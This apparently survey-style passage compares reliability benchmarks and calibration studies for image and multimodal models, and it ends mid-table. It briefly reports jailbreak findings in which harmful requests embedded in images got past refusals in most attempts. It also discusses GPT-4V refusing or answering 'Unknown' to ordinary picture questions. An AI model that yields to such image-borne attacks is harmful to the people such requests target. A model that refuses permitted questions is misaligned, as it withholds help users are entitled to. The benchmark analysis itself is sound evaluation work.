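Plex consists of two lines of models. ViT-Plex classifies images, and T5-Plex reads text and writes short text. Both add BatchEnsemble to an ordinary network. BatchEnsemble approximates averaging several networks but uses fewer resources, because the copies share most of their weights. Both lines also change the last layer. In the image models, the new layer allows for noisy labels, and in the text models it raises the uncertainty on inputs far from the training examples.

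The battery has three areas and ten types of task.

| Area | Types of task |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration, selective prediction, open-set recognition, label uncertainty |
| Robust generalisation | Accuracy on familiar data, covariate shift, subpopulation shift |
| Adaptation | Active learning, few-shot learning, few-shot uncertainty |

Label uncertainty concerns pictures that people label differently. If half the annotators call an object a cup and half call it a mug, the model should give each label half the probability. In active learning, the model's confidence determines which examples people label next, and the score depends on how quickly accuracy rises. Few-shot tasks allow 1 to 25 training examples per class.

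The developers fine-tune each pretrained model on one dataset at a time, then test it on familiar and shifted data. The battery uses 40 datasets, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for tests of distribution shift. In one medical test, the model learns to detect diabetic eye disease from scans of patients in the United States and then diagnoses patients in India, whose scans come from different equipment.

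In most tests, Tran and colleagues use the model's output probabilities directly as its confidence. They fine-tune a new copy of the model for each dataset, so no single set of weights produced all the results.

To get the score, they convert each metric to a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better, and take the plain average:

$$S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m$$

$M$ is 139 for the image models and 54 for the text models. Accuracy and AUROC enter the score as percentages, and ECE enters as 100 − ECE. The text score has no adaptation part because the adaptation tests covered only image models.

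The metrics share a scale but influence the overall score unequally. On familiar image data, ECE was generally below 2.5%, so nearly every model scored above 97.5 on those entries. Halving an ECE of 2% adds 1 point to one entry and about 0.007 to the overall score. Raising accuracy on one difficult dataset by 20 percentage points adds 0.14, twenty times as much, so a developer trying to raise the total would sensibly ignore calibration.

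The logarithmic score is rescaled as if a uniform guess were the worst possible result, but a confidently wrong model can do worse. With two classes, a uniform guess scores 0.69. The model in the earlier example, which was too sure of one wrong answer, scored 0.84, so its rescaled score would be −21 on a scale that is supposed to start at 0.

Tran and colleagues found that the score rose with model size for both images and text. It also rose when they pretrained the large image model on JFT, Google's collection of web images, instead of the smaller ImageNet-21K. A larger single model tended to score higher than an ensemble of four smaller ones that used roughly the same amount of compute.

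Larger models did worse on some individual measures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 93.6% for the small and medium versions of ViT-Plex and 89.2% for the large one. The drop may be partly noise, because the Plex models were over 99% accurate on this dataset, which leaves fewer than 100 mistakes among 10,000 pictures to compare with the right answers.

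Which of two systems was more accurate could also depend on the test population. On the American eye scans, an earlier ensemble not trained on web images was 91.6% accurate, against 90.0% for the large ViT-Plex pretrained on JFT. On the Indian scans, ViT-Plex led by 88.8% to 87.6%. Averaging the two results would make the systems look similar, so a clinic in either country would be better off using the results for its own country.

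### Whether one quantity can stand for the rest

Tran and colleagues also looked for a single quantity to predict the whole score. They correlated the image models' training loss, which measures how badly a model fits its training data, with their overall scores and their scores in each area. A correlation near −1 means that models with lower loss had higher scores, almost in a straight line.

| Training loss on | Overall | Robustness | Uncertainty | Adaptation |
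|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT (pretraining) | −0.977 | −0.973 | −0.762 | −0.982 |
| ImageNet | −0.566 | −0.957 | 0.038 | 0.440 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.517 | −0.965 | −0.271 | −0.360 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.494 | −0.909 | 0.173 | −0.376 |

Pretraining loss predicts the overall score very well, but it predicts the uncertainty part much less well. A straight-line fit accounts for 95% of the variation in the overall score and 58% in the uncertainty part, based on the squared correlations.

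Even the 58% probably overstates the link with calibration. Tran and colleagues correlated the individual metrics with loss on held-out pretraining data, and all but two followed it closely. The exceptions were ECE and the AUROC for ranking right answers. The battery counts the AUROC for open-set recognition as an uncertainty measure, but its correlation with predictive performance among these models was 0.99, so it presumably pulled the uncertainty score closer to the loss.

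The ImageNet row is the most relevant to the practice of judging a broad model by one classification task. How well a model fitted ImageNet was a very good predictor of its robustness score but almost useless for predicting its uncertainty score. The relationship was reversed for adaptation, where models with a higher ImageNet loss tended to do better. Good performance on a classification task is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence can be trusted on other tasks.

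The result is narrower than it appears. The robustness area includes accuracy on ImageNet, and the battery has seven shifted versions of ImageNet, so part of the −0.957 is a correlation between ImageNet and variants of it. Training loss also does not show how well a model will do on a test, because a large network can fit its training images closely without doing equally well on new ones.

More importantly, nobody would normally use training loss to judge confidence. A tester who adapts a model to ImageNet can measure its ECE and AUROC there directly. The table does not show whether those figures predict ECE and AUROC on other tasks, which is the question that matters for this method.

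The number and variety of models also limit what the correlations can show. The paper's comparison of open-set results lists 14 image models. If the correlations are based on about that many, and the models were independent of one another, a 95% interval around the 0.038 would run from about −0.50 to 0.56. That interval is wide, but it excludes values close to the −0.957 for robustness.

The models were not independent, however. They share one basic architecture and differ in size, pretraining data and a few extensions. If large models are better at nearly everything, two measures will correlate strongly across sizes even if they are unrelated among models of the same size. The top row also presumably covers a narrower group of models than the others, because only models trained on JFT have a training loss on it.

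The total is an unweighted average, so the choice of metrics determined how much each kind of measure counts. Calibration covers 14 image datasets, with two measures on each, while label uncertainty covers two datasets. Tran and colleagues also report the three areas separately, which reveals some of what the total hides, but each area's score is an unweighted average too.

Applying the result to a large multimodal model requires further assumptions. ViT-Plex can only choose among classes, and T5-Plex doesn't take images. In the battery's closest test to generating an answer, T5-Plex turns a customer's request into three labels, such as food delivery, Uber and order, all from a fixed set. Outsiders usually can't obtain the pretraining loss of a commercial model. Such models also go through a lot of further training on instructions and human preferences, which can change how they express confidence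 without changing their pretraining loss.

### What later batteries count as reliability

By 2024, researchers had built test batteries for models that take images as input and write text. The three discussed here tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their leaderboards are out of date, but their scoring methods are still worth examining.

*VHELM* (2024), a benchmark from Stanford University and three other institutions, treats nine aspects as necessary for capable, safe and reliable models: visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety. It maps 21 existing datasets to these aspects and tests 22 models. Its robustness tests include questions with typing errors, sketches, unusual pictures and pictures that contradict common facts.

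*MULTITRUST* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests 21 models on 32 tasks, grouped under reliability (truthfulness, safety and robustness) and social impact (fairness and privacy). Many of the tasks check whether adding a picture changes the model's behaviour on a text-based problem, which a test of an image classifier could not show. In one, the prompt contains private information and the model should refuse to reveal it. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, refused 51% of the time when given only the text, 26% when the prompt came with an unrelated picture, and 1.5% when the picture was related.

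The third battery, *HEMM* (Liang, Goindani and colleagues, 2024), mainly tests capability. Its developers sort 30 datasets by the skills they require, by how information passes between picture and text, and by practical use, such as healthcare or science. They leave robustness and fairness to future work. HEMM is relevant here because of how it normalises scores and because its developers compared the result with human judgements.

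None of the three batteries measures calibration or whether models give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Confidence was one of Plex's three areas, but these batteries omitted it just as the models became able to answer in free text. Rabanser and colleagues later included confidence in their metrics for agents.

Batteries can also use the same name for different tests. For safety, *VHELM* uses MM-SafetyBench, a set of pictures and questions designed to elicit harmful help, and measures the share of replies that an automatic classifier labels as toxic. The share was at or near zero for almost every model. But the classifier looks for offensive language, so it might well miss a polite explanation of how to sell a fake weight-loss pill. Zhang and colleagues used the same dataset for one of their tasks, but they counted refusals and successful attacks. They report that just placing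 a harmful request inside the picture succeeded 71% of the time against InternLM-XC2 and 80% against LLaVA-1.5. The two batteries tested mostly different models, so the figures don't directly contradict each other, but the near-zero toxicity rates still aren't good evidence that the models refuse harmful requests.

The batteries differ even more in how they treat refusals. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, ranks first overall in MultiTrust, where refusing is the right response in many of the safety, fairness and privacy tasks, but fourth in HEMM. Liang and colleagues attribute its low scores in HEMM partly to replies such as "Uncertain" and "Unknown" to ordinary questions about pictures, and to refusals on hateful memes and medical images. Their score compares the wording of each reply with a reference answer, so "Unknown" scores little or nothing and can score lower than a wrong guess. Under the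 scoring rule of Whitehead and colleagues, an abstention would have scored zero and a wrong answer less than zero. Judging whether GPT-4V was too cautious would require knowing how often it would have been wrong if it had answered.

### Win rates, worst models and average ranks

*VHELM* has to combine accuracies with scores from 1 to 5 that another model assigns to longer replies. It avoids rescaling them by using the mean win rate, the chance that a model beats another one picked at random. With $n$ models, $D$ main metrics and a score $s_{id}$ for model $i$ on metric $d$, and leaving ties aside:

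$$w_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\mathbb{1}[s_{id} > s_{jd}]$$

This solves the problem of unequal spread that affected Plex, but it discards the size of every difference. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, Palmyra Vision beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o by 88.1% to 87.9%. With at most 1,000 questions per scenario, that is a difference of about two questions, well within chance. It counts as one win, as does the result on PAIRS, a test of social bias, where the August version of GPT-4o scored 95.4% and Claude 3 Haiku scored 8.0%.

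Win rates also depend on which other models are in the comparison. The 22 models include three versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro with very similar results, so a model that beats one of them usually gets three wins.

Liang and colleagues use min-max scaling. They set the worst tested model on each dataset to 0 and the reference answer, compared with itself, to 1. A model with raw score $s$ therefore gets

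$$\frac{s - s_{\text{worst}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{worst}}}$$

Adding a model that scores below the current worst moves the zero point. Suppose the reference scores −1 and the worst model −4 on each of two datasets. Model E has raw scores of −2 and −3.2, and model F has −3 and −2. A very weak model is then added that scores −10 on the second dataset and doesn't change the minimum on the first.

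| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, before | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| F, before | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| E, after | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| F, after | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Both models appear to improve, and E overtakes F, although their answers haven't changed. Including the weak model shrank the differences on the second dataset, where F was ahead. In HEMM, two early open models, OpenFlamingo and Emu, came last on many datasets, so their scores set the zero point on those datasets. A value of 0.40 from this battery can't be compared with a later value from a different set of models.

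Zhang and colleagues rank the models in ten sub-areas and give an overall rank, which is not simply the average of the ten. InternLM-XC2 has a better average rank (6.5) than LLaVA-NeXT (7.7), but it is sixth overall and LLaVA-NeXT is fifth. Two reasonable ways of combining the same results order these neighbouring models differently, so a difference of one or two places in overall rank deserves little weight.

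### Whether the rankings agree

A model can have the best score on one dataset and still rank near the bottom overall. In *VHELM*, IDEFICS 2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, with 86.1% against 84.4% for the May version of GPT-4o. But it came 17th of 22 by mean win rate. The May GPT-4o led overall but scored 81.5% on a test with sketches and unusual pictures, well behind Gemini 1.5 Flash at 88.6%. *VHELM* nevertheless reports that this GPT-4o won every robustness comparison, and elsewhere lists robustness among the model's weaker aspects, so the robustness ranking needs some caution.

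Some of the disagreement concerns the form of the answer. The 80-billion-parameter version of the older IDEFICS scored 0.1% on VQAv2 and 73% on the yes-or-no questions of POPE. The VQAv2 score is unlikely to reflect how well the model interprets photographs. *VHELM* mostly requires an exact match with a short answer, and it reports that the open models often wrote long sentences despite being instructed to answer briefly. Failing to follow that instruction is a defect if software has to process the reply, but a person reading it might not mind.

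MultiTrust shows most clearly how far reliability measures agree for models that write text. The table shows some of its rankings of 21 models. Out-of-distribution inputs are unusual images and text, adversarial attacks deliberately alter the input to cause errors, and jailbreaking is getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

| Model | Out-of-distribution inputs | Adversarial attacks | Jailbreaking | Bias and preference | Privacy leakage | Overall |
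|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini Pro | 2 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 13 | 4 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 20 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 6 | 11 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 9 |

GPT-4V is consistently near the top, but the other models' ranks vary more between aspects. Gemini Pro, for example, is fourth overall but last for bias and preference. Across all 21 models, the published ranks for jailbreaking and for out-of-distribution inputs have a rank correlation of only 0.09. Even the two parts of robustness, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial attacks, have a correlation of only 0.41, which could be due to chance in a sample this small. The two parts of truthfulness agree much better, with a correlation of 0.85. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between most aspects, except for a few that depend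 on similar abilities, such as recognising what is in a picture.

MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 both build on Llama 2, a language model with safety training. MiniGPT-4, which left the language model unchanged, refused 79.5% of harmful requests presented as text in a picture. mPLUG-Owl2, which trained the language model further on pictures, refused only 14.5%. But mPLUG-Owl2 was 81% accurate at judging whether a situation in a picture was risky, compared with 43% for MiniGPT-4. The extra training seems to have improved the model's perception and damaged its safeguards, although the two models differ in other ways.

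HEMM compares its automatic score with human preferences. Five annotators made 1,000 comparisons between pairs of replies, and Liang and colleagues converted their choices into Elo ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses. The same four models ranked highest on both measures and the same two ranked lowest, though GPT-4V rose from fourth on the automatic score to second on the Elo ratings. The rank correlation across all 11 models was 0.85. This supports using the automatic score as a rough guide to which replies people prefer, but a preferred reply may still be wrong or too confident.

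General capability predicts the MultiTrust ranking only moderately. The correlation between the two overall rankings is 0.60, so capability accounts for about a third of the variation, whereas pretraining loss accounted for nearly all of the variation in the Plex score. The tests must explain part of the difference, since much of the Plex score measures some form of accuracy, while MultiTrust devotes more of its tests to refusals and bias. The choice of models probably matters too, because Plex compared closely related models that differed mainly in size and pretraining, while Zhang and colleagues compared models from many developers with different safety training. A buyer choosing among competing products is also comparing models from different developers, so a strong result on one part of a battery doesn't reliably show how a model will do on the others.

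## Comparisons of image classifiers built from pretrained models

Some studies compare many classifiers on one task, usually classifying ImageNet photographs, to find out whether accuracy, calibration and robustness change together. Most of these classifiers are pretrained models fine-tuned or prompted for the task, so the results also help separate the effect of the pretrained model from that of the adaptation.

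### Temperature scaling

Comparisons of calibration usually report ECE twice, before and after temperature scaling. This method divides every raw score by a constant $T$ before the softmax, so $T$ has the same role as the temperature $\tau$ in CLIP's softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The tester sets aside labelled pictures as a calibration set and chooses the $T$ that gives the best logarithmic score on them. Scaling doesn't change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

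Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs has clear and unclear pictures in its calibration set. On the clear ones, the winning score is 3 points ahead, so the confidence is 0.95, but only 82% of the answers are right. On the unclear ones, the lead is 1 point and the confidence is 0.73, but only 62% are right. Setting $T = 2$ halves the leads to 1.5 and 0.5, which lowers the confidences to 0.82 and 0.62. If the two kinds of picture are equally common, ECE falls from 0.12 to almost zero. A single value of $T$ works here because the classifier was overconfident on both kinds. If it had been overconfident on the clear pictures and underconfident on the unclear ones, no value of $T$ would have corrected both.

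With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose one picture has a single plausible alternative to the top class, with a logit 1 lower, and another picture has two, each with a logit 1.6 lower. At $T = 1$, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.71. At $T = 0.5$, they become 0.88 and 0.92, so the second picture now has the higher confidence.

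*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reports ECE both before and after temperature scaling, because much of a network's calibration error is often overconfidence or underconfidence on average, caused for instance by training for too long. Temperature scaling removes that part with a single constant, which makes differences between kinds of network easier to see in the remaining error.

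### Effective robustness

Robustness needs a similar correction, because a classifier that is more accurate on ordinary pictures is usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too. Effective robustness is the accuracy under distribution shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. The tester plots the two accuracies for many models and fits a line. For a model with ordinary accuracy $a$ and accuracy $a'$ on the shifted data:

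$$\text{effective robustness} = a' - f(a)$$

Here $f(a)$ is the value that the line predicts. Suppose models with 75% accuracy on photographs typically get 50% on sketches, and models with 85% typically get 60%. A model with 75% on photographs and 58% on sketches has an effective robustness of 8 points. A model with 85% and 60% has an effective robustness of zero, although it recognises more of the sketches. The result depends on which models the tester uses to fit the line.

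Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compare how 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet classifiers handle individual visual factors. They test the models on ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet pictures by what is unusual about them, such as an odd pose. CLIP models did better than their overall accuracy predicted on six of ten factors: subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and objects that are smaller or larger than usual. They did worse than the other classifiers on pose and partly visible objects, and about the same on background.

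Robustness also depended on the source of the training data. CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, were more robust to unusual shapes than models trained on OpenAI's own collection, but less robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. Increasing the LAION training data from 80 million to 400 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs raised overall accuracy but did not change this pattern. A general claim that CLIP is robust is therefore of little use to a buyer who expects odd camera angles.

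### From overconfident to underconfident networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident, and that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated even though they made fewer mistakes. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues checked whether this was still true by measuring 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and on many altered or newly collected versions of it.

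The best of the newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. These included the Vision Transformer (ViT), which treats a picture as a sequence of small patches. Within most families, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE on familiar pictures but were better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones. Zero-shot CLIP was well calibrated for its level of accuracy.

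More pretraining data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For a small BiT model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. For a larger BiT model, ECE was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 at the same three data sizes. This fits the Plex results, where ECE was one of the two measures that did not follow pretraining performance.

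Part of these small values is probably sampling noise. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with about 400 pictures in each. In a perfectly calibrated bin where half the answers are right, chance alone produces a typical gap of 0.02. Where 95% are right, the typical gap is about 0.009, so noise raises ECE less for accurate models. This effect can even reverse a conclusion. Among the BiT models, whether more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins.

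*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer). On ImageNet, the recent models were more accurate but had higher ECE, because they were underconfident.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

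If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling cut its ECE to a sixth of the original value, which was lower than ViT's. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration that Hekler and colleagues describe therefore seems to come mostly from general underconfidence, which anyone with some labelled images can correct. ViT would still be the better choice for a user who relies on uncorrected confidence scores.

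The cause is unclear. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the architecture, pretraining data and training methods may contribute, but they did not train new models to separate these effects. Label smoothing, a common training method, would tend to make a model underconfident because it trains the network towards a probability of, for example, 0.9 for the right class instead of 1. The study is good evidence that a very accurate classifier can be underconfident, but much weaker evidence that recent classifiers in general are, because it covered only three recent models and three older ones.

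A small difference in calibration may also matter little in use. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models in selective prediction. The first model's accuracy was 8 percentage points higher, and the second's ECE was 0.009 lower. The first had the lower total penalty as long as the models declined to classify no more than 70% of the pictures. This is expected because selective prediction depends on accuracy and ranking rather than on calibration.

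### Corrected confidence under distribution shift

Under distribution shift, confidence usually falls less than accuracy, so an overconfident network becomes more overconfident, while an underconfident one may become better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues observed both effects on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The recent models may have improved only because their accuracy fell closer to their confidence, which had been too low.

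This makes temperature scaling risky. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.73 to answers that are right 88% of the time. Fitting $T = 0.5$ raises the confidence to 0.88 and removes the calibration error. If blurred pictures then lower accuracy to 75% while the scores stay the same, the original confidence would be off by 0.02 and the corrected one by 0.13.

Correction also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-C, which contains pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures raised it by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth, and more elaborate corrections also raised it. Correction still helped ResNet and ViT on the two sets of real photographs that Hekler and colleagues used to test for shift. The recent models had lower ECE than the older ones even after a harmful correction, so the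 result is a reason to be careful with the correction but not to choose an older model.

Zero-shot models seem to keep the benefit of temperature scaling better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers do. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 models such as CLIP with ImageNet classifiers. Before scaling, some of the ImageNet classifiers had the lower ECE. Scaling reduced average ECE to 0.05 for the vision-language models but raised it to 0.15 for the ImageNet classifiers. The rise presumably occurred on the shifted test sets, because scaling seldom harms calibration on images like those used to fit it.

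The correction even carried over between different lists of classes. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, lowered the vision-language models' ECE on drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Forty or fifty labelled pictures were enough for most of the benefit. The correction probably transfers because zero-shot models have not been trained specifically on the classes in the calibration pictures. An ImageNet classifier has been trained on ImageNet's classes, so its confidence on clean ImageNet pictures is a poor guide to its confidence on sketches.

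### The training data of CLIP models

Tu and colleagues compared 84 zero-shot models and found that CLIP's reputation for good calibration came mainly from models trained on OpenAI's dataset. Models trained on 80 million image-text pairs from LAION were worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The table shows four models with the same image encoder design, ViT-B/16. Each result is an average over several test sets, most of them shifted versions of ImageNet.

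| Training data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 61% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs, filtered | 67% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 64% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| DFN, 2 billion pairs, filtered | 70% | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Filtering the training data for quality was associated with higher accuracy at both sizes, but not with better calibration after scaling. The MetaCLIP model has the lowest ECE of the four before scaling and the highest after it. A claim that one model is better calibrated than another is therefore incomplete without stating whether their confidence was scaled. A commercial model's calibration is also hard to predict from its type, because outsiders rarely know what data the developer used.

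### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised both its accuracy and its ECE on every test set Tu and colleagues used. The other groups of models showed no clear trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The zero-shot models remained better calibrated than the fine-tuned ones after temperature scaling was applied to both. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the increase alone does not mean that fine-tuning made the models overconfident.

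Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, followed one case through training. They used pictures from Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, and trained CLIP on some of the classes with MaPLe. This method learns a few extra inputs for the two encoders and leaves the original weights unchanged. After each pass through the training examples, they measured accuracy, ECE, and the distance between the new scores $P_i$ and the original CLIP's scores $\hat{P}_i$ over the $N$ classes:

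$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |P_i - \hat{P}_i|$$

At first, accuracy rose quickly and ECE fell. Accuracy on the training classes then levelled off, but the scores kept moving away from the original ones and ECE began to rise. Late in training, accuracy on the classes left out of training fell, and ECE rose markedly for both groups of classes.

The usual training objective helps explain this. For each example, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right class. A model that gets nearly every training example right can still reduce its loss on an example from 0.11 to 0.01 by raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99. Training therefore continues to increase confidence after accuracy has stopped improving.

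This result comes from a single method on a single dataset, and the model was underconfident at one of the stages that Lv and colleagues show. Their other results give some wider support for the link between $z$ and calibration. They multiply each picture's scores by $\alpha e^{-kz}$, which lowers confidence most where the scores have moved furthest from the original, and report better calibration with all five fine-tuning methods they tested on 11 datasets.

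Fine-tuning can also change which features of a picture determine the answer. Tu and colleagues tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow the shape.

| Version of CLIP | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.575 | 0.473 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet | 0.401 | 0.345 |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive objective | 0.561 | 0.448 |
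| CoOp (learned prompt) | 0.549 | 0.472 |
| Tip-Adapter (small added module) | 0.579 | 0.487 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models rely much more on texture. Fine-tuning with the contrastive objective largely avoided this but damaged calibration, which temperature scaling did not fully restore. A method that keeps one property of the original model may therefore lose another. CoOp and Tip-Adapter preserved both the original models' calibration and their lower reliance on texture fairly well.

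The same problem occurs with open-set inputs. Among zero-shot CLIP models trained on data from the same source, those with higher accuracy also better separated known classes from unknown ones. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, this correlation was no longer clear. An additional round of fine-tuning on a larger part of ImageNet improved detection of unknown classes but not calibration.

A fine-tuned classifier may misrepresent the calibration of the model it came from. Suppose a tester takes the image encoder from a large multimodal model, fine-tunes it on ImageNet and measures an ECE of 0.10. This value depends on the encoder, the training examples, the length of training and the new output layer, which the multimodal model itself never uses. A shorter run might have given 0.03 with the same encoder. Conversely, a careful choice of method and a fitted temperature can produce a well-calibrated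 classifier from a model whose own probabilities are poorly calibrated.

If the image encoder has a matching text encoder, as CLIP's does, the tester can also run it as a zero-shot classifier on the same pictures. The difference between the zero-shot and fine-tuned results shows how much fine-tuning changed performance, although the zero-shot result depends on the wording of the prompts and the list of classes.

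### Medical images

These patterns come mainly from ImageNet and its variants. Medical datasets usually have fewer images and classes, and the differences between classes can be hard for a layperson to see. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 images of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans.

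The models ranked differently on these datasets. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which both use convolutions (filters that detect local patterns), were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four, whereas on ImageNet ConvNeXt's uncorrected ECE had been more than twice ViT's. The recent models also no longer behaved unusually under shift. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin pictures, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Temperature scaling helped about as much on the skin pictures as on ImageNet, but less on the other three datasets.

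The breast result deserves the least weight because the dataset is so small. If a fifth of its images are used for testing, each of the 15 bins holds about ten images. A perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy in every bin would have a measured ECE of about 0.10 from chance alone.

Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, studied medical image classifiers built from contrastive models. They used four general CLIP models and four with medical pretraining, mostly adapted with a learned prompt and 16 examples per class. The images are retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of stained tissue. The table shows some of the results obtained without an added calibration method.

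| Model and pictures | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, familiar | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 69% | 33% | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| BioMedCLIP, retina | 67% | 59% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| QuiltNet, tissue | 87% | 46% | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| BioMedCLIP, X-ray | 74% | 75% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| MedCLIP, X-ray | 66% | 79% | 0.24 | 0.29 |

CLIP and BioMedCLIP seem equally good on familiar retinal images, but CLIP's ECE is more than twice BioMedCLIP's on retinal images from other sources. ECE rose under distribution shift in all 12 combinations of model and image type, even for MedCLIP on X-rays, where accuracy was higher on the shifted images. Part of the difference on retinal images could be due to the datasets themselves, because the results on familiar images are averaged over four datasets, while the results under shift come from training on one dataset and testing on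 the other three. Models with medical pretraining generally had lower ECE, but MedCLIP was an exception on X-rays.

Convolutional models had no clear advantage here. On familiar retinal pictures, the two CLIP models with ResNet encoders had ECEs of 0.044 and 0.058, and the two with ViT encoders had ECEs of 0.044 and 0.039. These results may differ from those of Hekler and colleagues because their fine-tuning changed the encoder, while a learned prompt leaves it unchanged. The retinal pictures are also of a different kind from theirs.

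Sharifdeen and colleagues then tested whether the calibration method that works best on familiar pictures also works best under shift. For each model, they ranked seven methods by ECE on both kinds of data and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if every pair of methods keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. The average over 30 comparisons was −0.06, which means about 47% of pairs kept their order, close to the 50% expected by chance.

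That result warrants some caution. In one of the retinal settings, ordinary prompt learning and a method that limits extreme scores had average ECEs of 0.0444 and 0.0445 on familiar pictures, so their order is arbitrary and can't carry over to other data. The results for another of the seven methods may contain an error, because three pairs of different models have exactly the same accuracy and ECE on familiar retinal pictures. Still, with an average so close to zero, a tester has no good reason to expect the best method on familiar data to remain the best elsewhere. Minderer and colleagues did find that the best models on ImageNet stayed among the best under shift, but they compared different models, not different corrections of one model.

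Results about fine-tuning methods also do not always hold across datasets. Tu and colleagues found that PromptSRC, another method that learns prompts, kept CLIP well calibrated on ImageNet. On retinal images, its ECE was about 0.115, while CoOp and two similar methods had ECEs between 0.035 and 0.048.

Even the direction of the error depended on the type of picture. Retina models tended to be underconfident, while two tissue models were overconfident. Sharifdeen and colleagues propose a training method that increases the correct class's lead over the others, mainly to correct underconfidence. It gave the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on familiar data, but in only 4 of 12 on shifted data. For QuiltNet on familiar tissue pictures, it raised ECE from 0.062 to 0.086.

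### Sets of possible diagnoses

A classifier can also express uncertainty by naming several classes. Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) examined this for cancer diagnosis in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*. They trained smaller classifiers on the features that large pretrained models compute from tissue images or gene activity, leaving the pretrained models unchanged.

The choice of task affected performance far more than the choice of image model. When classifiers built from the four image models predicted where a tissue sample came from, their AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.94 for breast cancer and between 0.63 and 0.65 for lung cancer. AUC here measures how well a classifier separates the classes, not how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Even with the same pretrained model, a result for one cancer would have been a poor guide to the result for the other.

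Hu and colleagues used conformal prediction to get sets of classes. In the simplest form of this method, the tester takes many labelled calibration cases, notes the probability that the classifier gave to the true class in each, and finds the level that 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new case, the set contains every class whose probability is at or above that level. If the level is 0.2 and the classifier gives four classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. About 90% of the sets will contain the true class, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases.

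| Task | Accuracy of top answer | Sets with the true class | Average size of set | Sets with one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
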